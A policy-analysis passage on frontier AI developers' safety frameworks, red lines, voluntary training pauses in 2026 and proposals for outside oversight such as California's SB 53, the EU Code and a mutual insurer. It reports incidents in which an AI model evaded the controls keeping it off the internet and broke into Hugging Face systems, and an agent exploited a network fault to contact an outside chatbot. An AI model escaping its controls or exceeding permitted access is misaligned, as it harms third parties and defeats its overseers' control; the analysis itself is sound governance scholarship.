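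Real developers will not always use their full allowance, because they also worry about lawsuits, customers and the harm itself. A relative clause can also raise standards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at comparable cost. Stelling and colleagues also report a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem, but a relative clause addresses it by letting the more careful company weaken its own safeguards.

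### Weakened pledges and actual pauses

The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as their models approached red lines. Some had made the pledge depend on competitors' actions. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the finding with a caution about the institute's advocacy. At least for Anthropic, anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies, without relying on the panel's opinions. But "weakened or voided" covers changes of very different sizes. For example, Anthropic removed a commitment, while Google DeepMind added a new consideration to its deployment decisions.

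By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support. The Future of Life Institute notes, however, that the three companies would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, did so at the same time and on verifiable terms.

OpenAI then paused some of its work unilaterally. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of its research models had evaded the controls that kept it off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two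 weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, the pause was triggered by an AI agent in training that exploited a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

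OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI described this delay and the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November. Under its new procedure, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*).

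These pauses are evidence against the more cynical view of self-regulation, because OpenAI stopped valuable work even though no rival had agreed to do the same. They also weaken the argument that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause alone, although pausing for two weeks is much easier than pausing for six months.

The pauses do not show that OpenAI's threshold worked as a red line. The first came after a break-in and the warning about Astra. It was also partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI itself judged whether those controls were sufficient and decided when to restart. In a statement reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

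Outsiders could not easily establish when the second pause began or what caused it, because they had only OpenAI's account of both. KQED carried an Associated Press report that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. In November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September and linked it to the network fault. Perhaps the company stopped work first and announced it days later.

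Anthropic, meanwhile, decided in August that it did not need to pause. It cited a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were sufficient as long as they held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Each company judged for itself whether it needed to pause, though both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. Neither was stopping development altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

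A voluntary pause is a single decision by a company's leaders, whereas a pause commitment is supposed to constrain their future decisions. OpenAI moved towards a more general rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, where it said that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. However, it said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power.

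### Telling learning from retreat

Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs that explain each revision, and they contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 with the unexplained edits at Google DeepMind and xAI. A published explanation lets critics test the argument, as Williams and Freund did, but it does not prove that the company would have reached the same conclusion if the old rule had been easy to keep.

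A stricter test is whether the new rule is as easy to check as the old one. xAI's rule fails because it uses the word "may." Anthropic's version 3.0 is mixed, because outsiders lost a clear condition for stopping but gained regular reports on models they would otherwise know little about.

It also matters whether a revision costs the company anything. By this test, OpenAI's changes to its monitoring look like learning. Before the July incident, it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its more capable models, and accepted the extra computing cost. Revisions that make the next release easier deserve more suspicion, especially if they come shortly before it. A company could still win back some trust through its later conduct, and thezvi has promised to admit error publicly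 if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

These tests would work much better if companies fully stated their risk tolerance. Outsiders could then compare each revision against it and see how much more danger the company had decided to accept, not just that the wording had changed.

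## Arguments that red lines need outside authority

Even a company that fully disclosed its risk tolerance would be deciding for itself how much danger other people should face. Critics who want someone else to make that decision cite legitimacy, conflict of interest and coordination, and each concern requires a different remedy. A body that represents the public would address legitimacy, an independent judge would address conflict of interest, and a rule that covers every leading developer, whoever writes it, would address coordination.

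### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Abiri and the supporters of the Global Call make versions of the legitimacy argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to bear the risk, including many who do not use the model.
2. Nobody may expose others to such a risk without authorisation from them or from institutions that represent them.
3. Developers decide how much catastrophic risk to accept without this authorisation.
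4. Therefore, developers have no right to make that decision.

Public opinion gives the third premise some support. An essay in Lawfare cites a finding that 80 percent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that US states may have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

A developer could reply that it already has tacit permission. Governments allow many dangerous activities, and in 2024 California's elected governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers. But people outside California had no say in that veto, and rejecting one bill does not mean approving whatever threshold a company later chooses.

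A better reply is that nobody needs a mandate to restrain themselves. A developer that halts at its own threshold exposes the public to less risk than the law permits, and it would be strange to call that illegitimate. This reply narrows the argument without defeating it. Companies are entitled to set their own thresholds, but staying below one does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable to the people who bear it.

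### Judging one's own case

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a company that oversees itself is not exercising oversight. The argument rests on the premise that governing means judging another party's conduct, with authority that does not come from that party. A developer that applies its own rules to its own models is judging itself. Sawaf compares this to a football team officiating its own match, or to drivers issuing their own licences. In these cases there is no referee or licence at all, rather than a poor one.

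This argument is persuasive about what "governance" means, but it does not show that self-imposed rules are useless. People can keep to a diet without supervision, and a developer's internal tests could prevent a disaster whether or not they count as governance.

The argument is stronger as a claim about incentives, because a developer that interprets its own ambiguous test results has a commercial reason to conclude that no threshold has been crossed. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* gives the example of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which did not stop the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution. Since the committee's decisions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it objected.

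Outside investigators face a similar problem when they rely on the company for access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

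Defenders of internal oversight can answer that serious scrutiny requires deep access to a model, which only its developer has. Sawaf accepts this but points out that financial auditors, drug regulators and bank supervisors all have inside access to the organisations they check. Sawaf proposes a separate system that would monitor a model as it runs, outside the developer's control and open to inspection by public authorities.

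Another reply is that some industries have policed themselves well. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* notes that US utilities founded INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that the nuclear industry's safety record then improved markedly. However, INPO's inspectors assess other companies' plants, and a government regulator oversees the same industry. INPO's success is therefore evidence for peer review with state backing rather than for a company judging itself.

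An essay in Just Security suggests Meta's Oversight Board as a partial model. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only funder. The essay's author, a founding board member, acknowledges these flaws and recommends that similar bodies for AI choose their own members and draw on an industry-wide fund. These bodies would also need to act before harm occurs, because a biological attack cannot be reversed the way a wrongly removed post can be restored.

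### Why one company may not hold the line alone

The coordination argument is that even a well-meaning developer will struggle to keep a costly commitment that its rivals have not made. Anthropic's chief executive makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), says the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

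An example with invented numbers shows why a requirement might be necessary. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that pauses makes the world safer. That added safety is worth 1 to every developer, but the developer that pauses gives up 3.

- If one developer pauses alone, it gets 1 − 3 = −2.
- If all five pause, each gets 5 − 3 = 2.
- If four pause and one carries on, the one that carries on gets 4.

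All five would be better off if they all paused than if none did, but each would do better still by continuing while the others paused. An agreement would therefore need a penalty greater than 2, the amount each gains by continuing instead of pausing.

The problem is easier if developers mainly fear falling behind. In that case, most of the downside of a pause disappears when everyone pauses, and each developer will comply as long as it can verify that the others are complying. Leading companies have said they would stop if their rivals verifiably did the same, which is consistent with this motive. But they also have strong commercial reasons to get ahead, so relying on verification without penalties would be risky.

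The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision to pause alone in September 2026, though that pause lasted less than two weeks. Another reply is that a common rule need not come from a government. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on one. A pact could solve the coordination problem among its members, but it would not bind developers that stayed out. It also would not address legitimacy, because five companies have no more of a public mandate than one.

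### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations supported it at its launch on 22 September 2025. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that national rules are not enough because AI's harms cross borders and competition rewards speed over safety.

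The campaign wants governments to enforce company commitments and to hold all advanced developers to shared thresholds. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the call, said at the launch that voluntary pledges fall short of real enforcement. Iliadis argued that an independent global institution would eventually have to define, monitor and enforce the red lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists on AI safety, proposes that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard.

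Outsiders also find red lines hard to word. Under one of the IDAIS lines, no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited. The attack may be evidence of a breach if the line concerns what a model can do, but probably isn't if it concerns actual losses.

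Both IDAIS and the essay on the OECD's site would make developers prove that their systems will not cross a red line. The essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove this, and argues that they should redesign their systems. Nuclear regulators take a similar approach. However, a strict agreement of this kind could keep many existing AI products off the market, which gives governments that want those products a reason to hesitate.

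Governments look very unlikely to meet the deadline, which is less than a month away. Sam Altman was still urging countries to adopt shared standards when he addressed the UN Security Council in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Some governments have taken a position between self-regulation and outside authority. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies what a framework must contain, including measurable risk levels, criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and planned safeguards.

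In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI, but this does not undermine the report's description of the law. The table applies the same distinction between company design and government verification to the five powers involved in setting and enforcing a red line.

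| Power | California's SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the line | Company | Company, with required elements |
| Measuring the model | Company, which sends the state summaries of some risks | Company, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can also test |
| Judging whether the model has crossed the line | Company first; courts can rule on whether it followed its framework | Company first; the AI Office can challenge its assessment |
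| Amending the line | Company, which must publish its reasons | Company, which must inform the AI Office |
| Punishing a breach | Courts, in cases brought by the attorney general | European Commission |

Both systems take the power to punish away from the company, and the EU does more to check the company's judgement. But the company still chooses the threshold, and so largely decides how much risk to tolerate. The California Assembly's analysis says that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

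Verification is weak too. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they specify (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report is more favourable, but it also calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

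In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach when it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do.

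OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. The company also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the dispute does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. But it shows that how a company words its commitments can affect its legal liability. Vague promises are harder to enforce, so a law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

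The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. A state official said in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company has to report only if all these conditions apply, but officials would often need a detailed report to know whether they do.

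Authorities have looked for other ways to respond. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a multistate letter to OpenAI about the attack, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Bonta and the state senator Josh Becker have also introduced a bill that would move more of the five powers to the state. Unlike SB 53, it would let public officials decide where to draw the red line. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A state office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent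 reviewers would verify monthly safety reports.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that society has to make deliberate choices about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

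OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word after reading the earlier ones, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)],

where *n* = *N*. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and perfect prediction would score 1. The measure gives developers a common number, but a number for general ability does not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards work. OpenAI says that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a separate question from how well they predict text.

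In its proposal, OpenAI takes the coordination argument seriously. It wants shared rules so that careful developers do not fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also accepts part of the legitimacy argument, saying that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But as Constantin points out, the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

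Without a number, nobody can tell whether the first limit would constrain any existing plan. Without an independent checker, developers would still judge their own safeguards, and without a penalty they could gain by breaking the agreement while others kept it. The proposal therefore does not yet set a red line, though these gaps are not proof of bad faith, since OpenAI presents the post as a starting point.

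### The case against relying on states

Governments have weaknesses of their own. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could change beyond recognition in that time. Arnold and Llerena, who favour stronger reporting laws, say that US states often lack the resources, knowledge and political legitimacy to handle national security matters. Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal models with other authorities that might understand it better.

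Governments can also abuse their authority. Just Security reports that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over military uses of Claude. Some commentators saw this as political retaliation.

Events in 2026 showed that a government can act quickly, though without much openness. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order had set up a framework for early government access to models, but described it as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result was, in practice, a licensing system. In November, The Information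 reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

These controls were easier to enforce than any company's promise, but they were a poor example of a red line. Developers need to know a limit in advance to stay within it, and voters need to know it to hold officials responsible. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear, but that claim is much weaker if the public cannot find out what the government decided or why.

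### Supervised self-regulation and a mutual insurer

A self-regulatory organisation under government supervision could combine industry expertise with public authority. The Lawfare essay that cites the poll on regulation uses FINRA, which oversees US brokers, as its model. The industry writes binding rules, but the government can reject or change them. Developers would still do much of the technical work but would no longer have the final say over red lines.

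Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that leading AI companies form a mutual insurer, owned by its members, to enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. They consider ordinary lawsuits inadequate because courts are slow and most cases settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

Insurance has improved safety before. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and better firefighting. In a mutual, one member's carelessness can cost all the others money. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly argues for shared liability, which would give rival AI companies a reason to monitor one another and might lead them to set up mutuals.

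This would ease the conflict of interest, since the companies checking a developer would lose money if they missed a danger. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly opposes letting developers hire private verifiers, who have no comparable stake in accuracy, and argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. Compulsory membership matters for a mutual too, because a developer that disliked its standards could otherwise leave.

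The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. A mutual with $20 billion could cover only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe that caused $200 billion in damage. Members would have too little financial reason to prevent the harms that red lines mainly concern. An AI insurer would also have to price catastrophes that have never happened, whereas Philadelphia's insurer could learn from frequent fires.

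Paying a premium also lets a developer take a risk that a red line would forbid. An insurer could stop a developer only if the law required insurance and the insurer refused to provide it. Even then, the mutual's members would be deciding what risk to accept on behalf of people outside the industry, unless a public authority set the limit first.
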